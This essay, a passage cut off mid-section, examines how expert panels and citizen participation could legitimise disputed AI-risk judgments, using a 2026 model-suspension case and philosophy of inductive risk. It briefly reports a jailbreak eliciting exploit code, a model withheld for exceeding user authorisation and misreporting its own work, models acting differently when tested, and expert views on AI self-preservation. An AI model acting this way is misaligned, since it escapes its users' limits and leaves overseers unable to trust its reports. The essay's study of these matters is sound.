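# Whether scientific advisers and public participation can make disputed technical judgments about AI risk legitimate

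## What would make a judgment about AI risk legitimate?

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence depend on technical findings about how capable a model is, how easily people can misuse it, and how well its safeguards hold. Competent experts often disagree about these findings for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and officials have to act before anyone settles the disagreement. A contested technical judgment is a finding that experts disagree about and that a public decision depends on. Two remedies with wide support are taking advice from appointed panels of scientists and letting ordinary citizens take part. Whether either helps depends on what would make such a judgment legitimate, meaning that it has a rightful claim on people who think it is mistaken.

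The United States had such a case in June 2026. On 9 June the AI company Anthropic released Fable 5, a model with filters meant to stop people from using it for hacking. A few trusted partners got Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model around its safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one instance, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it shut both models down for everyone.

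The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the finding was. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, described the jailbreak as making a cyber weapon operable. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the flaws were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Gold (2026), in *AI regulation is a mess, and Anthropic is caught in the crosshairs*, quoted Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook who had seen the research. Stamos thought some of the findings were valid but did not think they justified such a reaction. Dozens of security specialists signed an open letter against the order, and most of the specialists who spoke publicly sided with the company. But Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence, and outsiders had little information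 with which to judge the reasoning of the government's own experts.

### Three questions in one dispute

Part of the dispute was about whether the technique gave an attacker anything that other tools did not, which is a factual question that people can test. Anthropic tested it, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws and that every model the company tried could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read the research, came to a similar view, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

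Another part of the dispute was about how much evidence is enough. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the lawyer Dilyn Loveless set out the case for the order, which is that officials who think a jailbreak might give foreigners cyber capabilities should stop access first and argue over the technical merits later. Anthropic replied that a narrow jailbreak is not enough reason for a recall, because every safeguard in the industry has some such weakness and the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. No further test of Fable 5 could settle this disagreement, because it is about who should bear the consequences of a mistake while the facts are unclear. Philosophers call this problem inductive risk.

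Officials also had to decide how to respond. They could recall the model, limit it to vetted users, demand a better filter, or leave it available and monitor it. They recalled it but ended up with a better filter. Anthropic trained a new one that blocks the reported technique but also blocks harmless requests more often, and the Commerce Department lifted its controls on 30 June.

### Why the evidence does not choose the policy

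Evidence underdetermines a policy when people can accept all of it and still defend different decisions. Suppose two officials agree that leaving a model online carries a 1 in 100 chance of a serious attack, and that withdrawing it would remove that chance. If *p* is the probability of the attack, *H* the harm it would do and *L* the loss from withdrawal, then withdrawal is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than *L*, that is, when *p* is greater than *L*/*H*. One official thinks the attack would be 1,000 times as bad as withdrawal, so she should act on any chance above 1 in 1,000, and she withdraws the model. The other thinks it would be 20 times as bad, so he should act only on a chance above 1 in 20, and he leaves the model online.

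Real choices involve more than two options, and the losses fall on different people. Withdrawing Fable 5 took a tool away from people who defend computer networks, while leaving it available would have exposed anyone an attacker might have targeted. A single ratio of harm to cost doesn't show whose losses count, or how much. *Science, democracy, and the terms of engagement*, an essay in the Swiss research magazine Horizons, argues that research can describe the trade-offs a society faces, but choosing among them belongs to politics because any choice creates winners and losers.

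Other decisions about releasing models in 2026 were made in different ways. In the same month as the Fable 5 order, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. In September, the company itself decided to hold back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its tests showed the model straying beyond what users had authorised and reporting poorly on its own work. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, on a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and keeping it from giving up too easily. Tests can measure both qualities, but they can't determine how much of one to give up for the other.

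Evidence can still rule out some options. If Anthropic was right that rival models could do the same things, officials could consistently have tolerated the capability in all of them or restricted all of them. They could not easily have defended singling out one on the ground that it was uniquely dangerous. Yet Rozenshtein noted at the time that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar export controls on comparable models.

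### The evidence dilemma

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly (the UN Panel), thinks regulators often can't safely wait until experts agree. Policymakers need evidence for consequential decisions, it writes, but "by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late to make them". The Panel calls this the evidence dilemma, in which policymakers either act early on weak evidence or wait for strong evidence and risk acting too late.

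Speed is only part of the problem. Developers largely design the safety tests of their own models, according to the UN Panel, and government experts see mainly the data that developers choose to share. Models now get almost perfect scores on a growing number of standard tests, so these tests no longer distinguish very capable models from even more capable ones. Some models may also recognise when they are being tested and perform differently, so a reassuring score is weaker evidence than it looks. The Panel considers the dilemma serious but not insurmountable, and points to harder tests, methods for inspecting a model's internal workings, and monitoring after release. These would reduce the uncertainty but hardly remove it. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford remarks in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that testing cannot reveal everything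 a model might do in a new situation.

The Fable 5 affair was a small example of this dilemma. Officials acted three days after the release, but reviewing the evidence and repairing the filter took more than two weeks. If the jailbreak was as serious as Sacks thought, leaving the model up for those weeks could have caused serious harm. If Anthropic was right, its customers lost the model for little benefit. Waiting would also have been a decision, because the model would have stayed in use. So a regulator cannot earn acceptance just by waiting for proof. People need some reason to accept its judgment before proof arrives, if it ever does.

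### Having good reason to accept, and accepting

Legitimacy has two senses that are often confused. A decision has normative legitimacy if people have good reason to accept it as binding, even when they disagree with it. Perceived legitimacy depends on whether people do accept the decision, or the body that made it, as rightful. Philosophical argument can help assess normative legitimacy, but assessing perceived legitimacy requires surveys, experiments and records of compliance or protest.

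People can have good reason to accept a judgment and still reject it. If a regulator with a clear mandate from parliament, independent experts and published reasons restricts a model that millions of people like, many of them may call the decision illegitimate because they lose something by it. The essay in Horizons reports evidence of this pattern from research across European democracies. Citizens valued experts' independence and credentials, yet disapproved of their involvement in policy when it went against the citizens' own interests and values. Good results don't guarantee acceptance either. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), the legal scholar Abiri, who uses "legitimacy" in its perceived sense, gives the example of social media companies. They gave far more people the means to speak and organise, and the public still asked why a handful of firms should set the rules of speech.

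People can also accept a judgment more readily than the reasons for it warrant. Suppose a panel declares a model safe, and the public trusts the panel without knowing that the developer picked and paid its members. The judgment then has perceived legitimacy but very little normative legitimacy, and the public would probably lose trust if the arrangement were reported. A subtler form of this problem can arise without deceit. Abiri discusses Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about which posts to remove. Abiri argues that careful procedure of this sort can make such decisions less arbitrary but cannot justify the company's power to make them. Users who are satisfied with the procedure may have stopped asking why the company should hold that power, even though the question remains unanswered.

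A government that cared only about public acceptance could pursue it through secrecy or good public relations. Acceptance still matters because rules are hard to enforce without voluntary compliance, which, as Abiri stresses, depends on people recognising an authority as rightful. Evidence that people accept an authority is therefore never, by itself, evidence that the authority is justified, or vice versa.

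### Who had a say, how the work went, how it turned out

Political scientists commonly identify three possible sources of good reasons to accept a judgment, which they worked out largely in debates over the European Union. Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from political participation *by* the people, from output legitimacy, which comes from governing effectively *for* the people. Vivien Schmidt's 2013 article, *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added throughput legitimacy, which comes from the quality of the governing process between input and output. Schmidt judges that quality by the process's efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to consultation.

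| Ground | Question | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Who had a say? | A mandate from an elected legislature; records of who could take part and who did; signs that their views changed the decision |
| Throughput | How fairly and openly did the body work? | Published criteria and reasons; declared conflicts of interest; a chance for those affected to reply; review by someone independent |
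| Output | How good were the results? | Harms avoided and benefits lost, compared with what other decisions would have brought; how often the body erred in each direction |

The Fable 5 order had some input legitimacy, though not much, because Congress had passed the export control law on which the Commerce Department most likely relied. But Rozenshtein points out that nobody had used such controls to restrict access to an AI model before, and that the House had passed a bill in January to cover remote access to American technology because the existing law may not cover it.

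Critics of the order objected most strongly to its throughput. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says the government withdrew the models without warning through a secret letter, and a source told Gold that Anthropic at first had just 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A company can easily endorse a process in general and then fight every use of it, but Senator Mark Warner, who also accepted that some export restrictions may be warranted, made much the same complaint about the lack of clear rules and consistent standards. These critics could accept the power and still object to how officials used it. The problem continued after the case. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier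 models before release, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still confidential in September, so outsiders could not check which standards officials were applying.

Schmidt thinks that input and output can sometimes compensate for each other, as when people accept little participation because policy works well. Throughput is different because a good process won't make people accept bad policy or having almost no say, but an incompetent, corrupt or biased process undermines trust even when participation is wide and results are good. Schmidt draws this asymmetry from the scholarship and politics of the EU, not from a test of public opinion, so it is best read as a plausible hypothesis for AI.

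Output is an especially weak source of legitimacy here. A decision has no results on the day it is made, and even later, if a regulator blocks a model and no attack follows, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. A regulator may build up a record over many decisions, but with rare and catastrophic risks this happens slowly, and the only informative result may be a catastrophe. In these disputes, legitimacy therefore has to come mostly from input and throughput at first.

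### Advice, participation and the power to decide

A science advisory body is a group of experts appointed by a government or international organisation to assess evidence for decision-makers. Its members typically gather and weigh the available studies, note where specialists disagree, and publish what they think the evidence supports and how confident they are. This is meant to improve results, since decision-makers who understand a risk should handle it better. It is also meant to improve the process, provided that the members are independent and show their reasoning. The essay in Horizons uses the term "epistemic legitimacy" for the legitimacy a political system gains by drawing on knowledge to pursue sound policy. But advisers are appointed for their expertise, which gives them no obvious standing to say how much risk other people should bear.

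Public participation is meant to supply that missing say, and its main forms differ in who takes part and what they produce. In an open consultation, an authority publishes a question or a draft rule and anyone may respond. This costs little to run, but the respondents select themselves, and organised interests have more time and money to take part than most citizens do. In a mini-public, organisers choose citizens by lot to mirror the population, and these citizens hear evidence, question experts, deliberate and report. Citizens' juries are small mini-publics and citizens' assemblies are larger ones, and both usually end with recommendations. A deliberative poll is a mini-public whose members answer the same questionnaire before and after they deliberate, often alongside a control group that does not deliberate, so that researchers can estimate how far the discussion changed people's minds.

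Most of these bodies advise rather than decide. Deciding means making a choice that binds others, under some legal authority, and answering for it. The UN Panel makes this distinction when it describes its mandate as policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive. According to CEPA, a think tank, the American and British governments both reviewed Fable 5 before its release. Those reviews did not bind the Commerce Department, which restricted the model three days after it came out.

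The line between advising and deciding blurs easily in practice. An official who claims only to be following the science presents a choice among values as though the advisers had made it, and people who lose by that choice then blame the advisers. Advisers who slip a preferred policy into a summary of findings exercise a power that nobody gave them. Citizens' panels face a similar problem, because an authority may cite a panel's report as the will of the people when it agrees with the report and set it aside as mere advice when it does not.

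## How do values enter a technical judgment about AI risk?

Even when advisers make no recommendations in a report, they can make choices that depend on moral or political values. According to the value-free ideal, such values should play no part in assessing evidence. Defenders of the ideal accept that values guide which questions scientists study, what they may do to human subjects and how society uses the results. But they want to keep values out of how scientists gather data, interpret them and draw conclusions.

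Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, argues that the ideal leaves collective goals to democratic institutions instead of a handful of experts. Roussos (2023), in *Roles for scientists in policymaking*, describes another defence, which goes back to the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois. On this view, science can guide policy only if the public trusts it, and the public will trust it only if scientists seek only the truth. Betz is concerned with whether people have good reason to accept expert findings, while Du Bois is concerned with whether they will accept them. Critics who use the argument from inductive risk can share both concerns, but they deny that anyone can assess evidence for policy without weighing the consequences of error.

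### How much evidence is enough?

The classic version comes from Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Rudner set aside the familiar points that scientists choose their topics and have human biases, since a defender of the ideal can reply that these lie outside scientific method. His own argument goes as follows:

1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept and reject hypotheses.
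2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad it would be to be wrong, and that is an ethical question.

We want to be very sure before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison, but we can be less sure before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Statistical tests also require a choice about how sure to be. A researcher who uses the common 5 per cent significance level accepts that, where no real effect exists, they will find one about one time in twenty, and the data don't determine that figure. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists needed to be, before they set off the first atomic bomb, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

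In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas traces the term "inductive risk" to the philosopher Carl Hempel, who insisted that values are never evidence. For example, a disaster does not become more likely because it would be terrible. Values should affect only how much evidence one demands before relying on a claim.

An invented example makes this more exact. Two expert panels each have to declare a new model dangerous or safe, and officials will restrict it if the panel declares it dangerous. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *C* the cost of a false alarm and *L* the cost of a missed danger. (For the two officials in the earlier example, *L* was the loss from withdrawal, which they paid whether or not the danger was real.)

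| Verdict | Cost if the model is dangerous | Cost if the model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| "Dangerous" | 0 | *C* |
| "Safe" | *L* | 0 |

The verdict "dangerous" has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*, and the verdict "safe" has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. So "dangerous" is the better verdict when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Panel A thinks a missed danger would be nine times as bad as a false alarm. With *C* = 1 and *L* = 9, its cut-off is 0.1. Panel B thinks the two errors are equally bad, so its cut-off is 0.5. Both panels study the same tests and agree that *p* is 0.2, but Panel A declares the model dangerous and Panel B declares it safe. A newspaper would report that experts disagree about the model, but the panels disagree only about how bad a missed danger is compared with a false alarm. New evidence would end their dispute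 only if it pushed *p* below 0.1 or above 0.5.

### Could advisers just report the probability?

Both panels could have reported only the probability, 0.2. This is roughly what Jeffrey (1956) recommended in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, because the stakes of accepting a hypothesis depend on how it will be used. The evidence that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus may be good enough for inoculating pet monkeys but not for inoculating children. A scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis for everyone will therefore apply the wrong standard of evidence for either the vet or the doctor. If the scientist gives them the probability instead, each can weigh the consequences of a mistake for their own patients. Similarly, the same finding about an AI model may matter to a regulator considering a recall and to a company deciding whether to use the model for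 its payroll.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.2 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.2, and so has made the same kind of value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either. Jeffrey seems to be right, because having a degree of belief is different from accepting a claim about it. When advisers have a well-founded probability, they can report it and leave *C* and *L* to the people responsible for the decision.

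But well-founded probabilities may be scarce. Jeffrey conceded that his view needs a satisfactory theory of probability, and that many statisticians thought no number could be justified in many cases. For such cases, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under this rule, Panel A in the table above would declare the model dangerous, however small the chance that it is. Jeffrey thought the rule too pessimistic for general use but sensible on some occasions, and admitted that we have no account of which ones. So even choosing a decision rule involves an attitude to risk that the evidence doesn't supply.

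Douglas raises the more serious objection that scientists make value-laden choices before they have any probability to report. Her main case is a 1978 dioxin study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical that became central to regulating the chemical. Pathologists counted tumours on slides of female rats' livers. Others re-examined the same slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 for the paper industry, and got different counts. The seven pathologists in the 1990 review could not agree on how to classify the abnormalities, so they took majority votes. Their results led Maine to relax its rules.

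A pathologist who counts every doubtful growth as cancer protects public health at some cost to industry, and one who counts none of them does the reverse. Anyone who later calculates a probability from the counts inherits that choice, probably without noticing it. The pathologists could in principle avoid this by reporting a probability for every slide, as a follower of Jeffrey might suggest. But a large study contains so many such choices that no one can carry every alternative through to the end, so Jeffrey's division of labour works much better for the final verdict than for the steps before it.

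According to Douglas, scientists can ignore ethical values if the chance of error is negligible or an error would affect nothing outside the research.

### Could careful hedging save the ideal?

Betz's defence of the ideal goes further than Jeffrey's, because it does not depend on probabilities. Advisers can weaken a claim until the evidence supports it beyond reasonable doubt, by reporting a range, repeating the analysis under different assumptions, saying only that an outcome is possible, or making a finding conditional on a stated premise. Betz's model is the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, gives its authors. They give a full probability distribution if the evidence allows one, but may say only that scientists understand a process poorly if the evidence allows very little.

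Douglas (2009) had already criticised this strategy in her book on the value-free ideal, which starts from the gap that always remains between evidence and theory. In a passage that Betz quotes, she argues that advisers who state their uncertainty must still decide that the statement is accurate enough. Betz replies that doubt about the statement's accuracy fades as the statement gets weaker. Advisers can be as sure that they have failed to rule something out as they are that plutonium is toxic, and nobody thinks they need to weigh the ethical consequences of being wrong about plutonium.

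Betz is right that advisers can avoid value judgments in some statements by hedging them, but the most hedged statements can be nearly useless. Advisers could say of almost any capable model that it might help an attacker, and a regulator who acted on that alone would have to restrict them all. To be useful, advisers have to be more specific, which makes them more likely to be wrong. How specific they should be depends partly on whether it would be worse for officials to ignore a vague warning or to overreact to a specific one.

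Advisers also can't always choose the form of their answer, a problem Katie Steele raises in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2012). Officials often want findings on a standard scale that is coarser than the advisers' beliefs. Suppose a panel must call a danger "low" if its probability is below 20 per cent and "moderate" if it is between 20 and 50 per cent, but its members think the probability is between 15 and 30 per cent. Neither label fits, so the panel has to decide whether it would rather alarm officials needlessly or reassure them wrongly. Betz could say that the panel should report the range instead. That seems a good answer wherever officials will accept a range, and governments that want advisers to avoid value judgments should perhaps stop asking for single labels.

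Betz accepts that scientists may be unable to identify every uncertainty, and he treats value-freedom as an ideal to approach. Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, discusses a similar version, in which scientists should avoid significant value judgments "as much as possible". The argument from inductive risk doesn't refute this weaker ideal, which gives advisers a good reason to report a range rather than a verdict. But the ideal can't show that a finding is neutral just because experts produced it. *Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal* (2023) adds that someone can almost always make a reasonable technical case for another method or for more data. Interested parties with enough money can nearly always find a credentialed expert to make that case. An advisory body that rests its authority on neutrality is therefore easy to attack, even when it has done its work well.

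### Four places where this happens in AI assessment

In *Science-Based Policymaking*, Kurtulmuş imagines a government that will close any factory that harms public health, and a factory that emits a gas called X. The factory will stay open if nobody has studied X. It will also stay open if researchers call the evidence insufficient because they dislike false alarms, leave mental health out of their definition of health, or report only chemicals that harm more than 0.1 per cent of the population. All of this can happen without anyone lying or miscalculating. People who assess AI models face similar choices in at least four places.

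Values enter when assessors choose which harms to study. If a laboratory tests a model for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, but not for fraud or effects on lonely users, it will have no findings on the untested harms, and readers may assume the model is safe in those respects. Defenders of the value-free ideal accept that values may guide the choice of topic. But that choice becomes a problem when officials use the assessment to answer a broader question, such as whether the model is safe, because the list of tested harms then determines what "safe" means.

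Assessors must also decide what counts as failure. Suppose they send a model 200 dangerous requests, and it answers 10 fully, gives partial help with 30 and refuses 160. The failure rate is 5 per cent if partial help doesn't count as failure and 20 per cent if it does. If a regulator allows no more than 10 per cent, whether the model passes depends on how the graders classify the partial answers, much as the verdict did with the rat livers. Hiding the developer's name from the graders would stop them from favouring a company, but they would still have to decide whether partial help counts as failure.

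A safety test can find nothing and still miss a danger. If 1 attempt in 100 gets past a model's safeguards on average, testers who try 100 times will see no success about 37 per cent of the time (0.99 to the power of 100), while a million attempts by the public would succeed about 10,000 times. Douglas makes the same point about dioxin. With only 50 rats at each dose, researchers could not have detected a dose that gave cancer to one extra rat in a hundred. Countries that assumed dioxin has a safe threshold permitted levels about 100 times as high as countries that did not assume one, such as the United States. The UN Panel raised a further worry about AI, that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. So when the tests find nothing, someone has to decide whether the developer must show that the model is safe or the regulator must show that it is dangerous.

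Finally, assessors have to put their confidence into words. A panel could write that it found no evidence of meaningful help to attackers, or that it could not rule it out. Both statements may be true of the same results, but officials would probably react to them quite differently. A standard vocabulary only partly solves this problem. The IPCC has one scale for "confidence" and another for "likelihood". Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, notes that scientists, including IPCC authors, worry that the two are not clear enough for the people who use or read them.

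Roussos thinks philosophers have paid too much attention to inductive risk, because advisers also frame problems and suggest options. If advisers had presented the Fable 5 case as a choice between a recall and doing nothing, they would have shaped the decision even with a perfect estimate of the danger, because they would have left out the option that ended the dispute, a better filter.

### What advisers could do about their values

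Disclosure is the simplest remedy. Rudner thought objectivity required scientists to be precise about the value judgments they make, since otherwise they make them unconsciously and haphazardly. But advisers can disclose only the choices they notice, and many are built into the conventions of a field, such as the 5 per cent significance level. Scientists who follow these conventions act as if they held certain values without ever having considered them. Disclosure might also reduce trust if Du Bois was right about what the public expects of scientists. And people who learn whose values shaped a finding still have no reason to accept those values.

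Conditional findings leave more of the choice to others. Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, proposes that advisers state values as separate premises, without endorsing them, and offer several policy packages that serve different goals. The cut-off formula shows how this could work for Panels A and B. When *p* is 0.2, the two verdicts have equal expected costs if *L* is four times *C*, so the panels could have jointly found that the model warrants restriction if a missed danger would be more than four times as bad as a false alarm. If they could agree only that *p* lies between 0.1 and 0.3, the break-even ratio would lie between 9 and about 2.3. Officials who put the ratio above 9 should then restrict the model, those who put it below 2.3 should not, and the evidence would not settle the matter for anyone in between.

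This seems the best of the remedies for the final step of an assessment, but it gets unwieldy when applied to earlier steps. Four earlier choices with two options each produce 16 versions of the findings, and someone has to pick which ones officials will see.

Other philosophers want advisers to use values that the public endorses. Cairns distinguishes two forms of this proposal in *The WHO and the 'Whose Values?' Problem*. Andrew Schroeder would have scientists rely on the informed values of the public and its representatives, and prefer the more common values where people disagree. Zeynep Pamuk would have a jury of citizens question opposing experts and then deliberate about how to resolve the value judgment.

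Kurtulmuş shows that individual scientists could follow the public's values faithfully and still get the wrong result, even if everyone knew what those values were. In his example, the citizens of a coastal city want moderate caution about flooding. Climate scientists raise their best estimate of the probability of damage by a fifth, from 15 to 18 per cent, and economists raise their best estimate of the damage by a fifth, from $125 million to $150 million. The expected damage rises by 44 per cent, from about $19 million to $27 million, which is more caution than the citizens wanted. If three groups assessing an AI model each raised their estimates by a fifth and officials multiplied those estimates together, the result would be 73 per cent too high. Kurtulmuş concludes that advisory bodies should check the values in the evidence as a whole, when they combine it.

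The philosopher Stephen John proposes instead that different committees advise from different values, as a banker advises on money and a doctor on health, and that politicians combine the advice. Kurtulmuş objects that this doesn't help when one committee's figure is meaningful only when combined with another's. For instance, an estimate of the damage from an AI-assisted attack is not much use without an estimate of how likely the attack is.

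Doing all this for every judgment scientists make would take a lot of time, so Cairns proposes to democratise only some of them, particularly the choice of definitions. In 2003 the World Health Organization described an influenza pandemic as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illnesses". It dropped that condition in May 2009 and declared swine flu a pandemic in June, although the disease turned out to be mild for most people. A few officials had changed the definition at their own discretion, and the new definition helped trigger emergency plans around the world. Cairns compares definitions to legislation and their application to the work of judges. If the public controls the definition, experts can apply it without a vote on every case.

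A legislature or a citizens' panel might define what counts as serious harm or as meaningful help to an attacker, and evaluators would then judge whether a given model meets the definition. But a definition is probably not enough. Two panels of evaluators could share a definition of "dangerous", agree that a model has a 20% chance of meeting it, and still disagree about whether to call the model dangerous. Courts handle this problem with a standard of proof, which judges don't make up for each case. The public would likewise need some say over how sure evaluators must be, at least where the stakes are high.

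### When can an expert body rely on its expertise alone?

Governments often defend independent agencies by saying that their decisions are purely technical. Fjørtoft (2023), in *Inductive Risk and the Legitimacy of Non-Majoritarian Institutions*, calls this a claim to technical legitimacy. This claim assumes that the agency serves an undisputed common good, has the expertise to achieve it, and keeps values out of its work. Inductive risk undermines the last assumption, but Fjørtoft does not reject every such claim. He argues that an institution needs more democratic input into its values as its inductive risk rises, and that this risk depends on how uncertain its judgments are and how much harm its errors would do.

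Where uncertainty is low or errors do limited harm, an agency may only need to be open about the value judgments it makes. Fjørtoft puts central banks in the middle of the range of uncertainty and harm. In the 1990s the Bank of Canada caused or worsened a recession by acting on the theory, held by many economists, that very low inflation causes no lasting job losses. If that theory were true, it would be safe to leave interest rates to experts. Fjørtoft puts Frontex, the EU's border agency, at the high end, since its migration forecasts are very uncertain and can lead to action against migrants. Such an agency needs a robust way of bringing democratic values into its analysis as well as its operations.

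Fjørtoft distinguishes independence from value-freedom in answering a possible objection, that high stakes are a reason to leave experts alone. He accepts that independent experts may be the right people to make dangerous technical decisions, and he does not want voters to decide what is true. He argues that public values should only affect which errors the experts take more care to avoid. He leaves open how much inductive risk is too much and exactly how an agency should learn what the public values.

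By this standard, a body that judges whether frontier models are safe enough to release has a weak claim to technical legitimacy, since its evidence is uncertain and its errors could be disastrous. Its claim is weaker still if it can block a release itself, because its errors can then do more damage than if it only gave advice. Fjørtoft rates institutions by their average inductive risk, but for AI, rating their individual tasks may be more useful. Checking whether a developer really ran the tests it reported, or whether another laboratory gets the same score, leaves little room for values, so experts could do it legitimately with little more than openness about their methods. They should publish such checks separately from any verdict on safety, so that people who reject the verdict can still rely on the checks.

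## What do AI experts disagree about, and could more evidence settle it?

Publishing technical checks separately from verdicts is useful only if experts agree more about the checks than about the verdicts. Several research teams have measured what AI experts disagree about. Their results suggest that tests could settle some disputes, but that the dispute over the worst outcomes would probably continue despite most of the evidence likely to arrive by 2030.

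### Where 272 experts agreed

In a Delphi study, researchers question experts anonymously over several rounds, show them one another's answers and reasons, and let them revise their answers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asking 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable various groups are to the risk and how responsible each group is for dealing with it. All three rounds were completed by 214 experts.

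For these ratings, consensus meant that at least 90 per cent of the answers lay within one point of the median and more than 60 per cent lay exactly on it. By the end, the experts had reached consensus on 81 per cent of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14 per cent of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". This difference is partly arithmetic, because the median can be the top rating only if about half the experts or more chose it, whereas a middle rating can be the median even when the group is split between the two ends.

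Saeri and colleagues think the remaining disagreements are of different kinds. Better evidence could in principle resolve disagreements about who is exposed to a risk, which is largely an empirical question, but who is responsible for it is largely a normative one. For example, experts disagreed about whether companies that supply computing power or data are responsible for harms that arise when many AI systems interact. More data about those systems won't settle how much responsibility a company should bear for harms it contributed to only indirectly.

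This distinction is plausible, but it is the researchers' interpretation, which they did not test. They defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, and asked for a single rating. An expert who gave cloud companies a 2 may have made a moral judgment that they had no duty to act, or a mostly factual one that they could achieve little by acting. An advisory body could separate these judgments by asking about each separately.

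Experts disagreed about severity mainly over how likely a catastrophe was, meaning more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. On average, they put the chance of such harm by 2030, if nobody took extra precautions, at 21.5 per cent for AI with dangerous capabilities and 12.8 per cent for false information. Most experts' overall severity scores were close to "substantial", two levels below "catastrophic", but their estimates of the chance of catastrophe differed sharply, especially for risks with no history to learn from, such as AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend.

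The scale may have added to the spread in experts' estimates, because one expert may have pictured mass deaths and another a permanent dictatorship at the same level. Saeri and colleagues concede that harms on the same level may not be equally bad. So even an estimate that looks like a pure forecast can depend on a judgment about which harms are comparable.

### Do sceptics just not know the arguments?

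Perhaps experts disagree because some haven't read the research on AI safety. To find out, Field surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning (*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 2025). Their beliefs formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that people overstate catastrophic risks. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

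These are tendencies, and many experts did not fit neatly into either cluster. For instance, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both.

Many respondents did not know basic AI safety terms. Sixty-three per cent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than people, 15 per cent thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

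The evidence for this is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief (0.23 squared). The cause may also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Safety researchers, who know these terms from their work, were much less inclined than others to call the risks overstated, so they may account for much of the correlation.

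Field also ran an experiment, which tests cause more directly. Each participant read a randomly chosen short text, either one of three warnings about technology or a news article that did not mention existential risk. Their views hardly changed, whichever text they read. The texts may have been too short to change anyone's mind, and only 87 people got past this stage, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. But it doesn't support the hope that explaining the arguments would bring experts closer to agreement.

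The sample has other limits. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10 per cent replied, and people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. Only about 9 per cent of respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, had already tested the arguments at much greater length in April and May 2023. As Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, it brought together 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

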